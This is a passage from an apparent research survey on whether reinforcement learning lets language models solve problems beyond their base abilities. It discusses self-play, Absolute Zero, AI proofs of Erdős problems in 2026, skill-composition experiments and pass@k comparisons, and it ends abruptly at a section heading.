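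Brown pointed out that AlphaGo needed human games to get started. Many researchers came to see this as a flaw, and he thinks their focus on learning from scratch is partly why they overlooked the value of training on huge amounts of text. o1 resembles AlphaGo more than AlphaGo Zero, because it learned first from people and then from its own attempts.

### What a board game provides

Go has fixed rules, so a computer can work out the exact position after any move, and a simulated game is as real as one played on a board. Most things people discuss have no such simulator. A model can write a plan for treating a patient or running a business, but generating more text doesn't show what would happen if someone followed it.

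The rules of Go also determine the winner without error, which makes them a perfect verifier. An answer key is less reliable, because faulty reasoning can still reach the right answer, and many tasks have no key at all. In one of Brown's examples, a Sudoku is hard to solve but easy to check, so a patient solver will eventually finish it. In another, someone who doesn't know the capital of Bhutan will not find it by thinking for two years, and has no way to check a guess.

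A program that learns a game by self-play can play as many games as its owners can pay for. Its opponent is always equally strong, so each side has a real chance of winning and the result is informative. In RLVR, by contrast, the problems come from a list, and many may be too easy or too hard to teach the model anything.

Self-play also works from a random start, because one side wins even when both play badly. This is part of why AlphaGo Zero could learn without human examples. A language model that skipped pretraining would write random text and almost never earn a reward, so AlphaGo Zero's success doesn't show that a language model could do the same.

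### A model that sets its own problems

*Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a way to give a language model something like unlimited play. In its system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR), one model invents short programming tasks and then solves them.

1. The model sees a few earlier tasks and writes a new Python program with an input for it.
2. A computer runs the program. It rejects programs that crash, use unsafe operations or give different outputs on different runs, and it records the output of the rest.
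3. The model tries to solve tasks made from these programs.
4. The computer checks the solutions by running code, and the training algorithm updates the model for both roles, setting tasks and solving them.

Suppose a program removes duplicates from a list and adds up the squares of what is left. In a deduction task, the model gets the program and the input [1, 2, 2] and has to predict the output, 5. In an abduction task, it gets the program and the output 25 and has to find an input that produces it. Both [5] and [3, 4] are accepted, because the computer checks an answer by running the program on it. In an induction task, the model gets some inputs and outputs with a short description and has to write the program. No person needs to have solved any of these tasks beforehand.

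The model's reward for setting a task is 1 minus the share of attempts that solve it, or zero if none do. The reward is 0.75 if two of eight attempts succeed, and 0.125 if seven do. The model therefore gets the most reward for setting tasks it solves only occasionally. Tasks of this difficulty serve the same purpose as the equally strong opponent in Go.

AZR raised Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, an open model with 7 billion weights, from an average of 56.6 to 61.6 on three programming benchmarks and from 23.9 to 39.1 on six mathematics benchmarks. The combined average rose from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best earlier model of its kind trained on problems people had collected. The mathematics gain is striking because AZR's tasks were all about code. The model may have learned something general about careful reasoning, or it may have become more reliable at mathematics it had already learned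 in pretraining, and average scores can't show which.

The "zero" in the name refers only to the reinforcement learning stage. The training algorithm starts from a pretrained model, which also writes the first set of tasks. Pretraining had already taught this model Python and how to follow a description in English. The choice of starting model mattered, since the general-purpose version of Qwen2.5-7B reached a combined average of only 46.8. Larger Coder models also gained more from the same procedure, improving by 5.7 points with 3 billion weights, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. AZR therefore shows that a model can keep improving without new human problems, but not that it could have started without human text.

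### New mathematics in 2026

Programming tasks that a 7-billion-weight model can set for itself are unlikely to contain anything people would call a discovery. Open problems in mathematics are a better test, because no complete solution exists for a model to copy. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step, is also a very good verifier for them.

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tested five of the leading commercial models on 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked them from 652 that were open in August 2026. He chose those that seemed hardest and most interesting, and that would merit a paper in a leading journal if a person solved them. Each model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with up to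 $300 of computing and 72 hours, no internet and no human guidance.

GPT-6 Astra, then an unreleased OpenAI model, solved 2 of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then let Astra make further attempts, many with larger budgets, and it solved five in all. The extra attempts don't count towards its score because they varied in budget and set-up.

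| Problem | Subject | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Networks that are nearly two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Prime factors of sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Trees inside networks | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How dense certain networks can be | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

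Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which different selections always have different sums. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős asked how small the largest member can be in a set of $n$ numbers. The largest member divided by $2^n$ is 8/16 for the first set and 7/16 for the second, and the best construction before 2026 reached about 0.22. Erdős conjectured that this fraction can't go below some fixed positive number. Astra's proof shows that it can be made as small as anyone likes if the set is large enough.

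The disproofs of problems 1 and 74 contradicted what Erdős had expected, so Astra can't have reached them by repeating the usual opinion in the literature. Its arguments also varied when it solved the same problem several times. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and the four proofs of problem 126 also contain three.

These results may understate what the models can do. An earlier OpenAI model's ordinary proof for a different Erdős problem took 18 pages, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). A model could find a correct argument and still reach its spending limit while translating it into Lean. But Astra made between two and five complete attempts at each of 56 of the conjectures it didn't solve, and all 172 failed.

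By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems together had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the results page for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions came from the 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that OpenAI published on 6 October, in 372 groups of related results. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. The 372 groups equal about 9% of that number, but this is only a rough guide to the success rate because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough.

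Verification of these manuscripts is incomplete. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error, and corrected or clarified 14 others. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof, according to the blogger thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the independent group of mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the results.

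Lean also can't check whether a formal statement means the same as the original problem. A mathematician has to do that, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted about an earlier set of OpenAI results. This has already caused confusion over OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the argument in the accompanying paper, though Hansen believes the Lean version does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

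A later claim has had more checking. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Proving this is the first half of another famous problem. On 10 November, a committee of five outside physicists that OpenAI had convened accepted the result after checking that the Lean statement matched the problem. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not published when Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* appeared.

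### Whether self-training deserves the credit

If a language model writes a Lean proof that is correct, states the right problem and has no human predecessor, it has written something that no person had written. Astra's five solutions appear to meet this standard, and they count strongly against the claim that a model can't do better than its data. It is harder to say which part of the system made them possible, because OpenAI has not published how it trained Astra or the model behind the October manuscripts. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports OpenAI's September claim that a model had resolved more than 100 open problems in less than a month of training. This suggests that the training mattered, but it doesn't show what kind of training OpenAI used.

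These models learned a great deal of human mathematics before they solved anything new. In the Erdős test they could also consult the source files of 476,000 mathematics papers, though access to this collection had made no difference to accuracy on an earlier benchmark. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". A model that had only read Balaban's work and could complete a very long calculation might also have finished the proof.

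Other results look less like the completion of an existing research programme. According to Quanta Magazine, one AI solution to an Erdős problem, announced before August 2026, used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to that problem. Mathematicians soon solved other problems with related techniques. But Adamczewski and Bloom warn that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that experts need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one. A new combination might also reflect skills the model already had, which is the basis of a third view of self-training.

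A solution that seems new may already have been published. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Bloom replied that "open" on his website only meant that he didn't know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found published papers he had missed (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). An overlooked solution is less likely for the 68 conjectures, most of which mathematicians have studied intensively for decades. A model's solution could also draw on unpublished work. Two mathematicians working on Navier–Stokes, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026).

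Search can also produce large gains without changing the model's weights. OpenAI entered a version of o1 with extra programming training in the 2024 informatics olympiad, which allows each contestant 50 submissions per problem. Submitting 50 of its attempts at random would have scored 156 points on average. Choosing them using tests and a learned scoring function raised the score to 213. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the score was 362, above the threshold for a gold medal. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI used about 10,000 cooperating AI agents for just under four days, according to the Czech outlet e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal*.

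Training still matters when a model uses search, because search is practical only if the model produces promising attempts often enough. OpenAI also says that nearly all of the October papers came from one prompt to one agent, which would leave less room for both search and human guidance. Outsiders can't confirm this yet. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said that such claims should count as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

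Silver and colleagues separated the effect of self-play in Go from the effect of human data by training the same network both ways and comparing the results. A similar test in mathematics would train one copy of a base model on its own checked reasoning and another copy, for just as long, on human-written solutions. Both would then attempt the same open problems with the same papers, tools and computing budget. The base model, without either kind of training, should attempt them too, although it might fail only because it can't operate the tools.

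Neither OpenAI's announcement nor the paper by Adamczewski and Bloom contains such a comparison. The closest result is that Astra solved two problems and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none on the same budget. Astra's advantage on those two problems is probably real, because it solved problem 74 in all six of its attempts and problem 126 in all four. Without those repeated successes, a gap of two problems could easily be luck. The advantage could come from a larger model, better pretraining data or more reinforcement learning, and OpenAI has not said how the two models differ.

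## The view that it depends on the skills already learned

A third group of researchers thinks the effect of self-training depends on what a model can already do when training starts. The same procedure can make an existing ability more reliable in one model, add an ability to another and do nothing for a third, so these researchers think it is a mistake to ask what self-training does in general.

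This view separates atomic skills from compositions. An atomic skill is a single operation that a model can carry out, such as doubling a number or recalling where someone works. A composition combines several atomic skills. If $f$ doubles a number and $g$ adds three, then $f(g(4))$ is 14, because the output of $g$ becomes the input of $f$. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan et al., 2025) taught models such functions separately, without teaching the combination. According to Qu's summary, the models then learned to combine the functions through reinforcement learning, and this skill carried over to new settings.

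Later experiments have partly confirmed and partly contradicted this result. Nearly all of them use open models with 1 to 7 billion weights and artificial tasks, because researchers can control what such models have practised. In most, the model learns the atomic skills in an extra round of fine-tuning on worked examples generated by a program, so "what the model can do beforehand" includes more than what it learned in pretraining.

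### Three starting points

Qu proposes taking two measurements before reinforcement learning begins. One is the effective support described earlier, or how often complete solutions turn up within a feasible number of attempts. The other is the model's command of the parts. The experimenter gives the model each step of a solution separately, along with the correct intermediate result, and records how often it carries out the step. The score for the whole problem is the lowest of these rates,

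$$\hat c(x) = \min_j q_j ,$$

where $q_j$ is the success rate on step $j$. If a model manages three steps at rates of 99%, 95% and 40%, its score is 40%, because one unreliable step can spoil the solution.

The two measurements give three regimes, which Qu's test task illustrates. The task has two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, so 47150 becomes 71504. G adds three to the first digit and drops any carry, so 71504 becomes 01504. Each problem requires two to four operations in a row, including both F and G.

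- In the amplification regime, the model can do F and G and sometimes gets a whole sequence right. Reinforcement learning makes it succeed more often, but adds few problems that it could not have solved with many attempts.
- In the composition-limited regime, the model can do F and G separately but almost never in sequence. If training fixes this, problems that were out of reach even with many attempts become solvable, which is more than sharpening.
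- In the acquisition-limited regime, the model has never learned G. It needs worked examples, distillation or mid-training before reinforcement learning has much to build on.

A model might also solve whole problems while failing questions about their supposed parts. Qu treats this as a sign that something is wrong with the measurement. The model may have memorised the answers or solved the problems in a different way, or the questions about the parts may be badly designed.

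Qu created these conditions in three small models by varying the worked examples they saw. Each model then received the same 150 updates of reinforcement learning, with a reward only for a fully correct sequence. The table shows the share of attempts at new problems that succeeded before and after those updates, with the later figure averaged over three runs.

| Worked examples | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
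|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 mixed sequences | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6% | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 mixed sequences | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 mixed sequences | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

The middle row is the most informative. All three models could do F and G separately with almost perfect accuracy, but none produced a correct sequence in 9,600 attempts on the test problems. If the success rate on a sequence were the product of the success rates on its steps, as in the ten-step example earlier, the models would have been right nearly every time. A plausible reason is that practising single operations taught the models to stop after one, though Qu did not test this.

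Reinforcement learning did not improve the two Qwen models in that row, but Gemma reached 47.6%. Qu later found that before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts at each. Those rare successes were apparently enough for reinforcement learning to begin improving the model.

The models in the second row do not fit Qu's scheme well. They had seen G only inside mixed sequences and failed almost completely when asked to do G alone, so they look acquisition-limited, yet they improved. They could evidently use G in the middle of a solution, a skill that the test of G alone did not detect. Qu concedes that the experiment does not establish whether measuring the parts predicts anything beyond what the rate of complete solutions already predicts.

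### Where training supplied the combination

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) give better evidence that the component skills matter in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*. They generated biographies of fictional people, so no fact in them could have appeared in pretraining. Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to recall facts it had memorised and to read new facts supplied with the question. The composed questions need both skills. For example, a question might ask what the business partner of a firm's new chief editor does for a living. The accompanying text names the editor, but the model has to remember who the business partner is.

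Cheng and colleagues tested three levels of novelty. Some questions applied a chain of relations from the composed training questions to new people. Others put familiar relations in a new order. The hardest included a relation that no training question had used.

| Training | Familiar chains | New order | New relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples of each skill separately | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |
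| The same skills, with some of the separate questions used for reinforcement learning | 28.4% | 28.3% | 27.9% |
| Separate skills, then reinforcement learning on composed questions | 73.1% | 60.9% | 50.9% |
| Worked examples of composed questions only | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |
| Worked examples of separate skills and composed questions together | 80.1% | 62.9% | 43.3% |

Training by imitation on composed questions produced excellent scores on familiar chains but poor scores when a relation was new. The 18.4% figure appears as 7.8% in an appendix, which makes the contrast larger. Learning the skills separately and then practising combinations with reinforcement learning roughly doubled accuracy at all three levels.

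To check whether both skills were necessary, Cheng and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning on models that had learned only one of them, and these generalised poorly. They also tried models that had imitated a small share of the composed questions, enough to match the starting score of the model with both skills, and these hardly improved. Models with the same initial success rate therefore finished with very different scores, which is the kind of evidence Qu's experiment lacks. However, some models might also have made more varied attempts than others, so the comparison doesn't prove that the skills caused the difference.

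Cheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can synthesise new skills, but two results weaken that conclusion. First, the model already answered 24% to 35% of composed questions before reinforcement learning, so it could already combine skills in many cases. They reply that the trained model stayed ahead even when both versions had 512 attempts at each question. Second, imitation alone reached 43.3% on new relations (bottom row of the table) when the examples covered the separate skills as well as the combinations, so much of the benefit seems to come from the mix of material.

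The advantage of learning the separate skills first is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. Over three runs, models that learned these skills before reinforcement learning averaged 48.8% on new relations, compared with 31.5% for models that started from composed examples. On familiar relations in a new order, the two groups scored about the same, at 66.3% and 67.5%. With Llama-3.2-1B, learning the separate skills first was better only for new relations.

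Chaining more operations together makes a problem both longer and new. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, argue that earlier studies, including the one by Yuan and colleagues, confuse length with novelty. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 4, 3, 2 and 2 and a target of 16, one solution is 2 × 2 × 3 + 4, which has the pattern A × B × C + D. An experimenter can withhold a pattern while keeping the puzzles the same length.

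Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on puzzles with three or four numbers after removing the pattern A/B + C and 14 larger patterns related to it. They then gave the base model and the trained model 1,024 attempts at each test puzzle, or 10,240 attempts per pattern, and counted how often each model used a withheld pattern correctly on a puzzle that called for it.

| Withheld pattern | Base model | Trained model |
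|---|---|---|
| A/B + C | 127 | 5,631 |
| A/(B + C) + D | 0 | 619 |
| A/(B/C + D) | 0 | 438 |
| (A/B + C)/D | 0 | 21 |

The base model could write these patterns, and it produced one of them, A/(B + C) + D, 18 times across the whole test, but never on a puzzle that needed it. Training mainly taught it when to use the pattern, although the training set contained no puzzles built around it. In the main experiment, which withheld no patterns, the skill also extended to longer puzzles. The 1.5-billion-weight model's share of correct attempts rose from about zero to 36% on puzzles with five numbers and to 10% on those with six.

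Some combinations were much harder to learn than others of the same length. To produce 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) = 24, the model has to write "8 ÷" before it has worked out what comes next. When the small model divided one number by an expression containing three numbers, it was correct 61% of the time. It did better with three numbers on the left and one on the right (77%), and best with two on each side (88%). When Park and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a notation that puts every operator before its operands, the gap between left-heavy and right-heavy expressions mostly disappeared. A list of the model's separate skills would not have predicted this, because the difficulty came from the order in which the model had to write the parts of the expression.

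They found a hint of the same effect in a larger model, which has 32 billion weights and writes Lean proofs. Among proofs that split into two parts, 35% of the model's fine-tuning examples had most of the work in the second part, compared with 29% of the proofs it wrote after reinforcement learning. But they had to use the fine-tuning examples for comparison because the version of the model from just before reinforcement learning was not available.

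### Where training did not supply it

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, got a result that conflicts with that of Yuan and colleagues. They used arithmetic that wraps around after 10, so that 7 + 10 equals 6, and replaced the numbers with arbitrary symbols so that Qwen2.5-1.5B could not use sums it had already learned. In the composed problems, the answer to one small calculation is an input to the next.

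Krishnamurthy and colleagues compared models that had seen single calculations and worked examples of two-part problems with models that had seen only single calculations. Reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts substantially improved the models that had seen two-part examples but did not improve the others at all. They conclude that, in their setting, reinforcement learning extends a habit of combining calculations but does not create one.

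A second experiment in the same paper looked at whole methods of solving problems. Some problems give a starting number and ask for the result of several operations, while others give the result and ask for the starting number. A model can solve either type by working forwards through the operations or backwards from the end, but each method suits one type better. Krishnamurthy and colleagues taught some models to use only one method and others to use both at random.

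| Method taught | Finding the result | Finding the starting number |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 97.1% → 99.3% | 10.7% → 11.0% |
| Backwards only | 11.9% → 11.6% | 38.9% → 96.0% |
| Both | 64.3% → 97.1% | 27.1% → 94.1% |

The models that knew both methods quickly learned which to use for each type of problem. No model that knew only one method discovered the other, even though using it would have earned rewards on half of the training problems. When the reinforcement learning used only problems as easy as the worked examples, the single-method models did not improve on harder problems.

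Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, studied similar questions using more varied mathematics and a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B. For each pair of skills, they trained the model on about 1,000 problems that needed one skill or the other, then tested it on problems that needed both. It became much better at most of the separate skills, with accuracy on rotated polygons, for instance, rising nearly 70 points from 13%. Accuracy on problems that needed both skills usually rose by about 6 points or fewer, and it did not rise at all on those combining greatest common divisors with polynomial roots. The two best pairs gained 7.5 and 15 points, but these gains shrank when Sun and colleagues replaced either skill with a neighbouring one.

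They also tested problems that look familiar but call for a different strategy. In training, the model might count the five-letter words it can make from three c's, two a's and two t's, which it can do by listing cases. The test problem asks for the number of words of length $n$ when there are $n-1$ copies each of three letters. Listing cases quickly becomes impractical as $n$ grows. It is faster to count all $3^n$ strings and subtract the three that repeat a single letter, which gives 240 words when $n$ is 5.

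After reinforcement learning, accuracy on such problems stayed at or near zero in most of the seven settings. It rose 10 points in one setting, but the model still used the old method and solved only simple variants. In another, which asked for the rank of a matrix, accuracy on the test problems fell 30 points from 70%, while accuracy on the familiar type rose 56 points. Practice had apparently made the familiar method harder to abandon. These short training runs on 7-billion-weight models are weak evidence about the commercial models that solved Erdős problems in 2026.

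### What could reconcile the results

The studies differ in whether the reinforcement learning includes composed problems. In *OMEGA*, Sun and colleagues trained only on the separate skills, so the verifier never rewarded a combination. Cheng and colleagues also tried this, and accuracy on composed questions stayed roughly the same (second row of their table). *OMEGA* is therefore good evidence that learning separate skills doesn't by itself teach a model to combine them, but it doesn't contradict studies in which the model practised combining them.

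Training on self-generated reasoning can raise a model's score without adding an ability. For instance, if a model already solved 40% of composed problems before training, any gain could come from more often producing complete solutions it could already produce.

Practice on composed problems has no effect unless the model occasionally solves one. This probably explains why Gemma improved in Qu's experiment while the Qwen models, taught the same parts, did not. It could also explain the conflict between Krishnamurthy and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues, although neither Qu nor Krishnamurthy's team has tested that. Suppose a model can do every part but passes a result correctly from one part to the next only once in 100 tries. It solves a two-part problem 1% of the time and a three-part problem, which requires passing two results, 0.01% of the time. Krishnamurthy and colleagues sampled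 eight attempts at each of 1,024 problems. At those rates, one pass through the problems would yield about 82 successes if they all had two parts, but fewer than one on average if they all had three. If this explanation is right, their two-part worked examples helped by making successes on longer problems common enough to reward.

Countdown fits the same explanation. Before training, the model with 1.5 billion weights solved almost none of the four-number test puzzles, even with 32 attempts at each. Yet all three training runs that used only four-number puzzles succeeded. Park and colleagues had hundreds of thousands of training puzzles, so successes too rare to show up in a test could still occur during training. Untrained models also tend to guess several expressions per attempt, and some hit the target by luck. A model is less likely to get its first successes this way on a long calculation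 with one right answer.

The missing methods are harder to dismiss. The forwards-only models did not switch to working backwards, even though it would have helped on many of their problems and their pretraining data presumably included examples of people working backwards from an answer. For these small models, at least, putting known steps in a new order seems easier than replacing a method that fine-tuning has made the default.

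### Whether a new combination counts as new knowledge

The functions $f$ and $g$ determine $f(g(x))$ for every $x$, so anyone who knows both can work out the combination without learning another fact. People who think a model only reflects its data could therefore accept every successful experiment here. They would say that $f$ and $g$ came from outside the model and that training only drew out what they already implied.

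Supporters of learning from experience can reply that mathematics also consists of arranging known parts. Every Lean proof is a sequence of permitted steps from accepted starting points. Similarly, the rules of Go already determine the best move in any position. If arranging known parts could never produce new knowledge, then proving a conjecture that had been open for decades would add none, but mathematicians would say that it does.

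The conditional view makes more sense as a claim about abilities than about facts. A model that fails a task 9,600 times in a row cannot do it in any practical sense, even if it has the separate skills the task requires. If it can do the task after training, it has gained an ability. This contradicts the stronger ceiling claim, that a base model must already produce whole solutions at a useful rate, but is mostly consistent with the weaker claim, that the model must already have the component skills.

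But it isn't always clear what the parts are. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' models needed examples of combining before they could combine more, which suggests that combining is itself a skill. Pretraining text contains much multi-step reasoning, so a model that seems to invent a combination may be applying a pattern it learned from human writing. If researchers can add "knowing how to combine" to the list of parts after seeing the result, they can explain any success or failure by whether the model had all the parts. Qu's proposal to list and measure the parts before training guards against this, because it commits the researcher to a prediction. But it has so far been tested only on three small models, where counting complete solutions predicted the outcome better than testing the parts.

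## Do trained models solve problems their base models cannot?

If training only selects among solutions that a base model can already write, the base model should solve every problem that its trained version solves, given enough attempts. Researchers test this by giving both models many attempts and comparing their pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 also counts problems that the model solves only once in 256 attempts.

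The test requires access to the base model, which companies rarely provide for their strongest systems. Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from open models with 1 to 32 billion weights.

### How the curves can cross

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt. All $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$. Experimenters don't know $p$. They draw $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out how often a random selection of $k$ of those attempts would include a correct one:

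$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The denominator counts all the ways to choose $k$ attempts from $n$, and the numerator counts the choices that contain only wrong attempts. A benchmark's score is the average over its problems. If one of ten attempts is correct and $k=5$, half of the possible selections include the correct attempt, so the estimate is 50%. Substituting the observed rate of 10% for $p$ in $1-(1-p)^k$ would give only 41%. That shortcut gives too low a figure on average, whereas the formula above is unbiased, meaning its estimates would average to the true value over many repetitions of the experiment.

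Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and the base model solves each 5% of the time. The trained model solves the first 80% of the time and never solves the second.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 40% |
| 4 | 19% | 50% |
| 13 | 49% | 50% |
| 14 | 51% | 50% |
| 64 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is eight times as accurate on a single attempt, but more attempts can't raise its score above 50%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar two-problem example to explain why trained models often lead at small $k$ and fall behind at large $k$. Training can push the success rate towards 100% on some problems and towards zero on others.

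If a model never solves a problem in an experiment, that only means it failed every sampled attempt. As Wang and colleagues note, a model that fails 128 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. An average score also doesn't show which problems a model solves. A trained model could solve several problems that its base model didn't and still have a lower average, if it failed on a larger number that the base model solved.

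### Base models catch up

Yue and colleagues made the best-known comparison. For mathematics, they compared the base models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion weights) with versions that another group had trained with GRPO on school and competition problems. They tested these on six benchmarks, with up to 128 or 1,024 attempts per problem, and added two public models known for strong AIME results. They also tested two programming models and a model that answers mathematical questions about pictures, but the starting models for these had already gone through instruction tuning or distillation, so they were not strictly base models.

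In all three areas, the trained models were ahead with one attempt, but the starting models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then moved ahead. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, the 32-billion-weight base model led its trained version by about 9 points with 128 attempts each. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model missed.

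Reaching the same answers doesn't prove that the base model can reach them by the same reasoning. To examine this, Yue and colleagues took two AIME problems and measured how predictable the trained model's solutions were to the base model. Their measure was perplexity,

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_T}\right)^{1/T},$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $p_1$, $p_2$ and so on are the probabilities that the base model gives to each token in turn, given the question and the tokens before it. A perfectly predictable text has a perplexity of 1, and a text in which every token had a one-in-two chance has a perplexity of 2. The trained model's solutions had perplexities about as low as the most predictable of the base model's own solutions. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model is very likely to generate such solutions itself.

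Two problems are a small sample, and an average over tokens can hide a few unlikely choices. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens, and the base model gives a probability of 99% to 990 of them and 1% to the other ten. The perplexity is about 1.06, so the solution looks highly predictable. Yet the chance of making all ten unlikely choices in one attempt is 0.01<sup>10</sup>, or one in 10<sup>20</sup>. Different wordings can lead to the same answer, so the chance of reaching it would be better than that, but low perplexity doesn't show that the chance is good.

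Yue and colleagues' comparison with distillation is more persuasive. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of it trained by RLVR, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had learned from R1's solutions. The distilled model scored well above the base model at every $k$. Pass@k can therefore detect when training widens the range of problems a model can solve, and in this comparison only learning from a stronger teacher widened it.

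Yue and colleagues also followed Qwen2.5-7B during a training run on 2,000 competition problems.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

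Most of the improvement on new problems came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 hardly changed. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by 4.4.

On MATH500, an easier benchmark from a different source, the result was less clear. A commenter in *Tsinghua paper does RL really incentivize reasoning capacity*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that trained models did better even at pass@256. The base model scored 96.2%, and models trained with the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared scored 96.4% to 97.4%. A one-point lead is five problems out of 500, and the lead disappeared when GRPO training continued to 450 steps.

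### Lucky guesses

A model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, and this becomes more likely with more attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Models don't guess at random, but luck probably helps base models more than trained ones because base models' answers vary more. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that a base model with 4 billion weights gave an average of 9.4 different final answers in 16 attempts, while its trained version gave 8.0.

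Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model produced at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the base model could sometimes answer without reasoning. The base model then produced at least one sound chain of thought for five of six problems, not counting a seventh that was hard to judge, and the trained model for four of six.

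These samples are small, and it is hard to decide what counts as sound reasoning. Yue and colleagues print two AIME solutions by the 7-billion-weight base model as examples of correct reasoning. One of the problems asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. After several failed starts, the model sets up a valid equation. It then adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so its answer of 73 is right. The base model found a good method, but a stricter reader would not have accepted the solution.

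The programming results answer the objection better, because the curves crossed there too, and a program that passes a full set of unit tests is very unlikely to be a lucky guess. Luck may inflate the base models' scores on AIME, but it doesn't explain the whole pattern.

### Longer training

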